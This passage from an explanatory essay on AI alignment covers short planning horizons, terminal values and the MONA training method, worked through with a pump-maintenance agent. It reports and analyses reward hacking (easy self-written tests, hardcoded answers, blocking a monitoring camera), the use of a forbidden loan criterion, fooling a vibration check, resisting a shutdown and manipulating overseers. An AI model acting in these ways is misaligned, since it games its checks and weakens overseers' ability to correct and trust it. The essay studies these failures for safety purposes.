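Designers also need a way to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation, which repeatedly builds a model from part of the data and tests the resulting policy on a model built from the rest. This did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at each data size. But cross-validation can't detect effects that are missing from the data, such as greased bearings wrecking motors when no recorded run of the pump lasts a month and nothing in the records links grease to later failure.

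### Short horizons as a penalty on large estimates

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found another way to describe what a lower γ does. They studied algorithms that learn values by bootstrapping. For these, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping γₑ, multiplying every reward by γₑ/γ, adjusting the learning rate and adding a penalty:

penalty = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ) × (estimated value)²

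With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, this raises rewards by 10 per cent and adds a penalty of 0.05 times the square of each estimate. The penalty pulls large estimates towards zero, which reduces the influence of chance errors but also shrinks accurate predictions of large losses.

The penalty also depends on how often a state appears in the data, and is zero for states that never appear. In tests on small grids, Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ helped most when data were scarce and evenly spread, and when the agent moved slowly through the possible states. With simulated robots, a γ of about 0.99 worked best after 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values generally worked better after fewer steps. The method is poorly suited to rare disasters because the states that lead to them may hardly appear in the data.

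Designers can also restrain a planner without shortening its horizon. Arumugam and colleagues computed plans as if some of the planner's actions would be random. This makes the planner less likely to choose elaborate plans that work only if the model is exactly right, and the benefits were similar to those of a lower γ. Because the horizon can stay long, a greased bearing still counts as a loss of 1,000 on day 30.

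### Trusting the model only where it works

A model may be accurate in some situations and useless in others, so a single horizon for all of them ignores good predictions or relies on bad ones. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns how much model error will accumulate from each state. The method then combines forecasts of different lengths, giving less weight to those with more expected error.

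One experiment tested a method that adjusts the length of its forecasts, using a maze of four rooms and a model that was exact in three rooms but predicted random positions in the fourth. The method used longer forecasts in the three rooms where the model was accurate and almost none in the fourth. It learned faster than an agent without a model, while a version with a fixed forecast length failed to learn reliably. Each forecast ended with a learned estimate of the rewards still to come, so shortening the forecast didn't remove later rewards from the objective.

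When the agent had to learn the model at the same time, the method gave no advantage until Xiao and colleagues trained the model only on the half of each batch of data with the lowest expected errors. For the pump agent, the discarded half could include the data on seized bearings, because failures are rare and hard to predict.

### When the agent can't see the damage

Poor sensors can also make a long horizon less useful. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states, then grouped the states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one of them. The Blackwell discount factor, beyond which a longer horizon no longer changes the best policy, tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all the states looked the same, an agent with γ = 0 did as well as any other.

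In another experiment, agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. With perfect sensors, the longest horizon worked best. With moderate sensor noise, some shorter horizons worked better, and with heavy noise the agents couldn't learn the task at any horizon.

The random problems don't show that short planning is safe for an agent with poor sensors. When several states look the same to the agent, the calculation treats them as equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Suppose an agent running a pump can't tell a working motor from a wrecked one. Greasing the bearings would make a wrecked motor more likely in the factory, but the calculation leaves this effect out. To learn about it, the agent would need a better sensor or a record of its own repairs.

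### Evidence from recent world models

A *world model* is a learned model that can simulate an environment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists limiting forecast length among several remedies that reduce but do not eliminate compounding error. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a trained system at different planning horizons, changing nothing else. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the system's usual setting of 6 steps.

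However, inaccurate predictions are not always the reason long plans fail. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The two with the most accurate one-step predictions did worse than random actions when the goal was far away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found that a model's error after 15 planning steps was only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moved. The paper attributes the failures to the planner's objective, and notes that the planner looked only 25 environment steps ahead when its goals were 100 steps away. Shortening the plan would not fix such problems.

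A model can also forecast further by taking larger steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared two models trained on robot data. The one that predicted in small steps was more accurate up to about one second ahead, but the one that made one large jump was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) trained a model to predict over intervals of different lengths. On the longest version of a navigation task, success rose from 36 to 68 per cent, although the higher figure comes from the best of three planners.

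The pump agent could use the same approach by learning from maintenance records how often greased bearings fail within a month, instead of simulating 30 days of wear. That forecast takes one step, so daily errors can't compound. These experiments used control tasks and robot data, so they are only indirect evidence about language-model agents.

### False benefits and real harms

Suppose the pump agent's model wrongly predicts that an overhaul costing 50 points today will save 200 points on day 30. The model also correctly predicts that greasing the bearing, which earns 2 points more today than replacing it, will cause a loss of 1,000 on day 30. The agent's choices depend on its daily discount factor:

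| Daily γ | Overhaul with a false benefit | Bearing with a real harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Carries out the useless overhaul | Fits the new bearing |
| 0.9 | Leaves the pump alone | Fits the new bearing |
| 0.8 | Leaves the pump alone | Greases the bearing |

Any discount factor γ between about 0.82 and 0.95 leads to the right choice in both cases. This range exists because the real harm is 500 times as large as today's gain from greasing, while the false benefit is only four times the cost of the overhaul. If the model predicted a false saving of 25,000, the ratios would be equal and no discount factor could get both choices right. Discounting depends on the size and delay of a predicted effect, not on whether the prediction is true.

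The limit that Jiang and colleagues proved offers little reassurance about harms like this one, because its first part grows with the range of possible rewards. If the pump's daily reward can be anything from −1,000 to 10, the range is 1,010. (Adding 1,000 to every reward makes them all non-negative without changing the best policy.) At γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the limit allows a loss of about 90,900 points from the shorter planning horizon alone.

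Jiang and colleagues defend short planning as a way to pursue a long-term objective. They evaluate every policy with a discount factor of γₑ = 0.99, so they can measure the loss from a horizon that is too short. If the designers' own measure of success ended at midnight, it would not count a motor wrecked after midnight, and they would have no reason to lengthen the plan.

The advantage of short planning also shrinks as models improve. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, studied agents that face a series of related tasks and use data from earlier ones to build better models of later ones. As the agents accumulate knowledge, longer horizons become worthwhile. A pump agent with records from hundreds of similar pumps would benefit less from planning only a few days ahead.

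## Can a short objective count the state in which the agent leaves the world?

A short plan protects an agent from its own bad forecasts, but it also leaves out real losses that arrive after the plan ends. The agent can take those losses into account without planning any further if it adds a terminal value for the state in which the plan ends. With a plan of n steps, it picks the actions with the highest score:

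score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Here sₙ is the state after n steps and V(sₙ) is its terminal value. For the pump agent, the n steps run until midnight, and V assigns a value to the condition in which the agent leaves the pump.

### Why an exact terminal value is enough

Let V*(s) be the highest return that is still possible from state s. Every long plan consists of n actions and a continuation, and the best continuation from sₙ is worth V*(sₙ) however the agent got there. If the agent uses V* as its terminal value, the highest score over n steps therefore equals the highest return over the whole future:

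V*(s₀) = max [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV*(sₙ)]

For any n, including 1, the agent makes the same choice as it would with an unlimited plan, apart from ties. The one-step version is the Bellman equation, which Bertsekas (2024) sets out in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) conclude that an agent with exact values could find the best policy by acting myopically.

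An agent rarely has exact values, but it may not need them. Adding 100 to the terminal value of every state changes no choice, because only the differences matter. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten cells. A small reward lies just to the left of the agent's starting cell, while going right brings a penalty at first but more reward in the end. They halved the agent's discount factor and gave it an estimate of each cell's value to make up for the shorter horizon. The agent found the best policy when the estimates came from moving at random, but not when they came from following a short-sighted policy. Moving at random earned even less from the starting cell than the short-sighted policy did, but the estimates based on it rose and fell across the cells in the same way as the true values.

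### A charge for the greased bearing

The factory can keep midnight as the end of the objective and deduct a charge if the agent leaves a greased bearing behind. Since greasing earns 10 today and a new bearing earns 8, any charge above 2 makes the agent fit the new one. The correct charge depends on what happens after midnight (ignoring discounting):

| After midnight | Correct charge | Score for greasing | Score for a new bearing |
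|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the pump and the motor fails | 1,000 | −990 | 8 |
| Mechanics stop the pump the next day to replace the bearing | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Mechanics replace the bearing during a stop they had already planned | 1 | 9 | 8 |

In the last case, greasing is the right choice. It gets the pump running sooner, and the proper repair costs almost nothing later.

However, V* assumes the best possible continuation. If the mechanics forget the job one time in 100, the expected charge is about 11, and the agent should fit the new bearing today. The terminal value should therefore reflect what people will probably do next, which may be worse than the best they could do.

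### Terminal costs and constraints in engineering

Control engineers have used this device for decades in *model predictive control*, a method for running robots, chemical plants and energy systems. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) explains how the controller measures the current state, uses a model to find the plan with the lowest cost over the next few steps, carries out only the first action and then plans again. Engineers usually count costs instead of rewards, so they add a terminal cost for the state in which the plan ends. An accurate terminal cost allows a shorter plan. The terminal cost matters less with a long plan, and many engineers set it to zero.

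Good terminal costs remain hard to construct for complicated systems that involve chance, according to *GP--RL--MPC* (2026). One solution is to learn them. Bertsekas points out that the chess program AlphaZero has much the same structure as a predictive controller. It searches through possible moves, and a neural network trained in advance evaluates the positions where the search stops.

Engineers can also impose a *terminal constraint*, a rule about where a plan may end. Suppose a car is 9 metres from a wall and moving at 4 metres per step. At each step, it can change its speed by 1 before it moves. A planner that looks two steps ahead and earns reward for distance will keep the speed at 4, because the car is still a metre from the wall after two steps. But after the first step, the car is 5 metres away and needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid a crash.

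To prevent this, the engineers can require every plan to end in a state from which the car can still stop. At speed v, the car must have at least v(v − 1)/2 metres left. Under this requirement, the planner has to brake immediately. From any state that meets the condition, braking leads to another state that meets it, so a car with one permissible plan will have another at the next step. Engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*.

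*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) adds that shrinking the set of permitted final states also shrinks the set of states from which the controller can start. If the rule required the car to be standing still after two steps, no plan could satisfy it for a car already moving faster than 2.

Designing the permitted set can be difficult. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) instead extend the plan by a second stretch and multiply the penalties in that stretch by a weight. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough weight makes the controller reliable from any state from which it can get close to its target within the first stretch. With such a weight, a plan that ended the first stretch anywhere else would incur too large a penalty.

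For the pump, a terminal constraint might require that at midnight the pump can run for 30 days with routine maintenance. Unlike a charge, this rule allows no exception for a repair that earns a lot today. But a terminal constraint only guarantees that a safe continuation exists. The car's controller can still brake at the next step, whereas the pump agent's episode ends at midnight, so someone else has to do the maintenance.

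### Short plans for escaping danger

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined a terminal value with a constraint. Their simulated robots had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A neural network proposed each action, and a *shield* checked by simulation whether a simple backup policy, such as braking, could still bring the robot to a safe stop afterwards. In earlier versions of this method, the backup policy took over whenever the check failed, which often left the robot stuck in front of an obstacle. The new version looks for a plan of n steps that maximises

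r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where Q is the network's learned estimate of the return from the last planned state and action. The plan may pass only through states from which the backup policy could still stop the robot. In one example, two routes around an obstacle look equally good within the plan, but one leads to a puddle further on. The planner takes the dry route because Q includes the cost of the puddle.

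In the hardest test, the goal lay inside two thick rotating walls, each with a small gap. For one type of robot, the shield intervened 24 times per run, compared with 240 for the older method, and the average return was 13.0 instead of −0.9.

Banerjee and colleagues repeated this test with plans of one, five and nine steps. Five steps gave much higher rewards than one and needed far fewer interventions. Nine steps led to faster learning than five, but final performance was the same.

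One step would have been enough with an exact Q, so its poor result probably reflects errors in the estimate. Longer plans reduce the effect of these errors because they discount Q more. If Q is wrong by at most ε, the planner may overrate one final state by ε and underrate another by ε. A decision based on an n-step plan can therefore lose at most 2γⁿε, provided the planner finds the plan with the highest score. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 1.8ε for one step, 1.2ε for five and 0.8ε for nine. But longer plans need more computation, and five steps already took about 0.4 seconds per decision.

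Early in training, when the terminal value Q was still poor, some robots got through the walls but then failed to head reliably for the goal. They didn't crash, because the safety check doesn't depend on Q. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a similar result on a real industrial robot arm. Planning made up for inaccuracies in the learned value, and hard constraints kept the arm safe in situations that the value's training data didn't cover.

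The guarantee in Banerjee and colleagues' method requires a perfect model of a deterministic world and covers only the dangers the designers have listed.

### Rewards for keeping later tasks possible

Designers can't list everything that an agent should leave intact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose a terminal value that doesn't need such a list. Their agent earns extra reward at the end of its task for being able to do other tasks afterwards:

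extra reward = β × the average of γᵏ over all possible later tasks

Here k is the number of steps a later task would take, and β sets the importance of later tasks. The agent also receives a fraction 1 − γ of this reward at each earlier step, as if the task might end at any moment. With γ = 0.9, a task that involves a vase five steps away contributes 0.59 to the average if the vase is intact and nothing if the agent has broken it.

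An older method rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting state. This fails if the task requires an irreversible action. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette loses all of this reward when it breaks the first one, so the reward no longer discourages it from causing further irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

But rewarding later tasks can lead an agent to interfere with other people. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. No later task can involve the sushi once the customer has eaten it, so the agent takes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a later task only to the extent that the task would also have been possible under the baseline. If the agent had done nothing, the customer would have eaten the sushi, so the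 agent gains nothing by removing it.

The researchers tested these rewards in small grid worlds and counted unwanted actions per run:

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks a vase | Traps a box in a corner | Traps boxes while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Able to do later tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Able to do later tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

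These results use exact calculations, which ran out of memory in a larger world with three coins. A neural network that estimated the rewards could handle that world, but the agent still trapped a box about once per run, compared with three times without the extra reward.

To count delayed harm, the comparison with the baseline also has to start at the right moment. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the comparison restarts at every step, then once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's results with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the beginning of the run.

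This reward might still not protect the pump, because it assumes that whoever does the next task will do it as well as possible. A capable mechanic could replace the greased bearing before the motor fails, so greasing it would leave most later tasks possible. The method therefore discourages wrecking the motor directly more than it discourages leaving a repair that others might forget.

### Rewards for other people's prospects

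Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for what others can expect to achieve after it leaves. The terminal value is the others' expected return, averaged over guesses about what they want and multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In their test, two agents each had to make a box, one after the other, and both needed the factory's only key. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent left with the key and the second couldn't finish. With a small positive coefficient, the first agent returned the key on its way out. With a large one, it carried wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent, even though the second agent could have fetched them with no more effort.

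A low coefficient can be enough when a small effort prevents a large loss. In a related experiment, both agents worked at the same time, and the coefficient set the share of the second agent's reward that the first received throughout. The first agent lost 1 point by returning the key and saved the second 90, so returning it increased the first agent's total reward at any coefficient above 1/90.

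If the others' prospects are bad, however, the agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if it receives a negative reward for every step, doesn't discount future rewards and can always reach an end. The pump agent can't avoid the penalty this way because it can't delay midnight.

### Learning to undo

A robot in training often needs someone to reset its environment after each run. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do this themselves. One policy learned the task, and another learned to return to the starting state. Before each action, the second policy estimated how well it could get back to that state afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the second policy blocked the action and took over.

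In a puck-pushing task, this method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a running robot that could fall off a cliff, it earned more reward than ordinary training with about a tenth as many resets. The estimates were least reliable early in training, when the second policy had little experience of what it could undo.

Restoring the starting state suits practice runs better than repairs. The pump agent starts with a stopped pump and a worn bearing, so restoring that state would undo the repair.

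### Where the terminal value comes from

If an agent learns its terminal value from its ordinary reward, the value omits whatever the reward omits. Partial-episode bootstrapping, which estimates the rewards after a time limit, has this weakness. With many months of records, the pump agent could learn that greased bearings lead to lost running hours, because its reward also counts running hours on later days. It wouldn't learn to protect a pipe from a corrosive solvent if damage to the pipe never affected its reward.

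A broader terminal value covers more harms but can also give the agent a reason to control the future. Suppose the terminal value is 10 points for each of the next 30 days on which the agent expects the pump to run, and there is a 20 per cent chance that managers will shut the pump down for all 30 days. Preventing the shutdown is then worth 0.2 × 300 = 60 points before midnight, which is 30 times the difference between the two repairs. Without the terminal value, the agent would gain nothing by preventing the shutdown.

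Alamdari and colleagues describe a version that could remove this gain. The agent loses reward if it leaves others with worse prospects than they had at the start, but earns nothing for improving them. Since the pump's prospects in the morning already included the risk of a shutdown, the agent couldn't gain by preventing it. But if the managers decided on the shutdown at noon, the prospects would fall below their morning level, and the agent would again have a reason to interfere.

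The terminal value can also be wrong. A penalty that is too low may do no harm, as when the inspector deducts 3 points for a loss of 1,000, but one that is too high can stop the agent from making a sensible temporary repair, which loses 1 point in the planned-stop case.

Errors that the agent can influence are more dangerous. Suppose the factory bases the charge on a vibration reading at midnight. Adding a rubber mount takes half a point off the agent's score, but makes a greased bearing give the same reading as a new one. Greasing the bearing and adding the mount then earns 9.5 points, compared with 8 for the proper repair. Raising the charge wouldn't help, because the agent would still avoid it by adding the mount. An overseer who judged the repair as well as the reading might notice the mount.

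## Can an overseer supply the foresight that the objective lacks?

An overseer who judges a repair as soon as the agent chooses it can take next month into account, even if the agent's objective ends today. To discourage greasing, the pump agent's supervisor only has to deduct more than the 2 points it gains, as with the inspector's deduction at midnight. This works even if the agent doesn't care about the motor, as long as the supervisor thinks of it.

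### From approving actions to scoring steps

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2014 that an agent could choose actions by predicting approval instead of pursuing a goal. In his example, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly a human named Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. On the website Arbital, Christiano grouped such *approval-directed agents* with agents that imitate their users, because both serve what a user wants done in the short term.

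Hugh also has to rate actions that Arthur doesn't take, and he should rate each action as if it had not happened. This matters when an action could change the overseer's mind. Suppose the pump agent could give its supervisor a misleading report. An agent that maximises the rating it actually receives would gain if the report fooled the supervisor into rating it highly. Christiano's agent would gain only if the supervisor, before reading the report, would approve of being misled.

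The research organisation Ought (2022) described a similar choice for an AI that advises a business. Developers can reward the adviser for decisions that turn out profitable, or train it to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance. They can also combine the two by having people shortlist good options and a predictor of long-term results choose among them. If the results take decades, developers can't wait for them, so someone has to judge the decisions in advance.

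*Process supervision* usually means scoring each step of a system's work as well as, or instead of, the final result. Scoring each step doesn't by itself make the objective short-sighted. If a system is scored on each line of a proof, ordinary reinforcement learning still trains it to maximise the total, so it may write a strange line now to earn more for later ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat the source of the reward and the horizon of the training as separate choices.

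### MONA's objective

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), combines a one-step objective with an overseer who looks further ahead. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, up to the end of the episode. A MONA agent maximises

r₀ + A₀

where A₀ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the present action helps with the rest of the task. The approval works like a terminal value, but it comes from an overseer's judgement.

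Farquhar and colleagues compare what the two agents have an incentive to control. They use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each event to the things it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. For a pump agent with a month-long objective, one such chain runs from today's repair to the pump's condition tomorrow to tomorrow's reward.

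The MONA paper proves that the ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from its action to the end of the episode. The MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It gains nothing from a trick that would raise only later rewards, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer now. The theorem covers only the incentives that come from training.

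A one-step objective need not limit how well the agent performs. If the overseer's approval equals the best return still available after each action, MONA finds the best policy, for the same reason that one-step planning works with an exact terminal value. If the approval equals the return an expert would go on to achieve, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Unlike an imitator, it can pick a better action than the expert would.

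### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that solved programming problems in two steps. The model wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then wrote the program. A second language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it was not instructed to check whether they covered the problem well. The program's score depended on how many of the first model's own tests it passed.

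An agent can exploit this by writing easy tests. For example, if the program has to count something in a list, the agent could use an empty list in every test, and a program that always returns zero would pass.

Ordinary training added the two scores, with the test score weighted at a tenth of the program score. If easy tests lost 0.3 points for quality, the agent's total would fall by only 0.03, so writing them would raise the total if it increased the program's pass rate by more than 3 percentage points. MONA used the same scores but trained each step only on that step's score.

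The researchers ran each method ten times. The ordinary agents learned to write easy tests and programs to match them. They scored higher than the MONA agents on their own tests, but lower on a separate set of thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents also tried easy tests during training, but didn't settle on them. The model was already so good at these problems that it had little room to improve, so the researchers had told it to start as a bad programmer. They believe this instruction affected how it explored.

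The one-step objective only partly explains why the MONA agents wrote good tests. It removed the reward for making the second step easier, but if the grader had judged only correctness, easy tests would have scored as well as thorough ones. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that the grader probably gave thorough tests higher scores although nobody had asked it to. He thinks this is probably the main reason the MONA agents avoided easy tests. The team didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. MONA made the agent indifferent to the later reward, so if Lindner is right, a slight difference in the overseer's scores was enough to determine which tests the agent wrote.

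In a second task, which involved loan applications, ordinary training led agents to use applicants' nationality even though the rules prohibited it, while MONA agents ignored it. An auction experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't reliably produce the collusion between bidders that the researchers expected, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

### Blocking the camera

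The researchers studied longer tasks in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera's view, it can push in two boxes and get nearly 2. Blocking the camera yields more reward than the intended solution unless it takes at least 100 more steps, which is impossible because an episode lasts at most 50.

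The overseer was ideal because its approval came from the calculated value of following the intended policy. With a one-step objective, the agent pushed in a single box. The researchers then included several steps of reward in the objective before adding the approval. The more steps they included, the more likely the agent was to block the camera.

Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent perform the intended task less consistently, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, agents with some horizons still performed well without blocking the camera. But a designer couldn't find a safe horizon by looking for the highest score, because blocking the camera raises the score.

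A shorter horizon isn't always safer or less profitable. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a one-step agent happens to earn 91 while a two-step agent earns −91. A short-sighted agent might also set up a trick by accident, because the set-up looks good in the short term too.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, revisited this experiment and tried replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one. The paper is a preprint by a single author and has not been through peer review. Its figures for the original methods come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, not from new training runs:

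| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer had two predictors, one for the intended behaviour and one for the trick, and an action's approval was the difference between their predictions. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it hardly ever did the task. It had only 1,536 steps of training, compared with about a million for the original agents. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe. With more training, the agent might get better at the task, or it might start blocking the camera.

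### Approval that depends on results

An overseer could judge an action more accurately by seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A fixed model finished the task after the agent's first step, and approval for that step depended on the result. The agent again learned to use nationality, even though its own objective covered only one step. In the causal diagram, this kind of approval restores a path from the agent's action, through later events, to the objective for its current step.

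They describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. For the pump, these might be:

| How the supervisor scores a repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the month's maintenance herself | The agent can't learn plans that she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the repair will be if the agent continues | She may misjudge it |
| Asks a research team or a prediction market | They may foresee a high score without noticing that it comes from a trick |
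| Finishes the month herself in a simulator | The agent may steer her into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the month in a simulator | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
| Waits a month and scores the real result | The incentives are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used it.

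### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training on approval makes the overseer's job much harder without clearly making agents safer. If an agent sends an email and nobody can yet tell whether it was a good one, ordinary training can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward, but an overseer who gives approval has to decide immediately. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of Go can recognise a win, but only a very strong player can score each move well.

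Ngo also argued that ideal step-by-step feedback already includes long-term value. If designers knew the right reward for every outcome, the best approval to give an action would be the total return it makes possible. A myopically trained agent would have to work out that return to find the action with the highest approval, so it may need to plan just as much as an agent trained in the ordinary way.

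The same argument works in reverse. For any approval function, some ordinary reward makes the same actions best:

reward = approval of this action − γ × approval of the best next action

If the present action has an approval of 8, the best next action has an approval of 5, and γ is 0.9, the reward is 8 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. An ordinary agent then values the present action at 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8, the same as its approval.

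This equivalence fails if an agent can tamper with its training. An ordinary agent gains by seeking situations where it can raise its own reward, while a myopic agent has no reason to do so. Ngo accepts this but thinks it matters little in practice, because an agent is unlikely to discover such tampering by accident. An agent that managed it would probably have intended to, and designers need to prevent that intention from forming.

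He was more worried about manipulation. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book, and the imagined propaganda might persuade her. If she can't imagine the book in such detail, Ngo argues, she probably can't supervise difficult engineering either. To approve the right nuts and bolts for a rocket, she would have to foresee months in advance how they will fit into the design.

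### Replies to the objection

Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, agreed that approval is harder to give and that myopic training may not lead to myopic thinking. He defended approval on the grounds that a small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan score highest, whereas a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. In one experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Someone judging each manoeuvre would not have approved of the circling.

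Mistaken approval may also be easy to correct. In Shah's example, an agent is booking a restaurant table. The overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, then sees the wrong page and approves going back. This works if the agent can undo the step, but it wouldn't help if a solvent had already corroded a pipe.

Ngo replied that someone watching the boat could just as well have corrected the reward. He also argued that an overseer who approves of whatever collects the most berries will approve of gaining power, since power helps an agent collect berries. Shah answered that the overseer would see an attempt to take over the world and disapprove of it.

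Shah and Ngo came to agree that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thinks people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and that an overseer with AI assistance could stay more capable than the agent. Ngo thinks that training a very capable agent would require the overseer to predict outcomes, in which case she might as well look at the actual outcomes. He suggested that she could score each action after watching the whole run, but accepted that this would leave her more open to manipulation, a concern that the loan experiment supports.

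Hubinger argued that imitation avoids the problem in the novel example. If the overseer writes her own paragraph and the agent's score depends only on how closely its paragraph matches hers, she never has to judge the effects of the agent's writing. Ngo called this a reasonable point but doubted that imitators could compete with other systems.

Lindner gave another reply in his interview with Filan. He accepted that a manipulative policy could be the best one under MONA. But training changes a model gradually, and he thinks training is much less likely to find such a policy when each step towards it has to look good to the overseer.

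MONA's experiments don't settle the dispute. Ngo's equivalence is between an approval function and a different reward designed to match it, while the experiments used the same feedback for both methods. They show that a shorter horizon can prevent a trick when the feedback is held fixed, but not that an overseer does better by giving approval than by putting the same effort into designing a reward.

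### Harm that the overseer misses

With MONA, a later harm lowers an action's reward only if the overseer foresees it. An overseer who knows that a solvent corrodes pipes can take points off when the agent chooses it. If she doesn't know, the agent will use the solvent whenever it is the fastest option, even if the agent can predict the corrosion. An agent with a month-long objective that included damage to the pipes could learn from experience to avoid the solvent, whatever the overseer knew.

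The overseer could ask the agent to explain its choice before she scores it, but the agent would have a reason to leave out the corrosion. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they can make it easier for an agent to cheat within a single step.

Partial foresight can be worse than none. Filan points out that the most dangerous overseer is one who foresees a good result but not the bad way the agent will get it. Suppose the pump agent wants to hire a contractor who guarantees that the pump will run all month but plans to disable the overheating alarm. If the supervisor foresees only that the pump will run, she gives high approval. If she also foresaw the disabled alarm, she would refuse, and if she foresaw neither, she would have no particular reason to prefer the contractor. Lindner thinks overseers will rarely be in this position, but agrees that a prediction market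 could be.

### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They advise designers to make each step small enough that an overseer can judge it and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. A chat assistant can flatter a user in one reply, and the pump agent can grease a bearing in one repair, so the outcome in both cases depends on the overseer's judgement.

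MONA can also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see its value in advance wouldn't have approved of it. Filan thinks the example is less clear, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it.

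Lindner is optimistic that a MONA agent could still far surpass its overseers, because judging an idea is usually easier than having it. He says he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself. Filan suggested measuring this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how much better than the amateur it became.

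Farquhar and colleagues (2025) didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to avoid detection.

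## What happened when systems were trained on people's immediate reactions?

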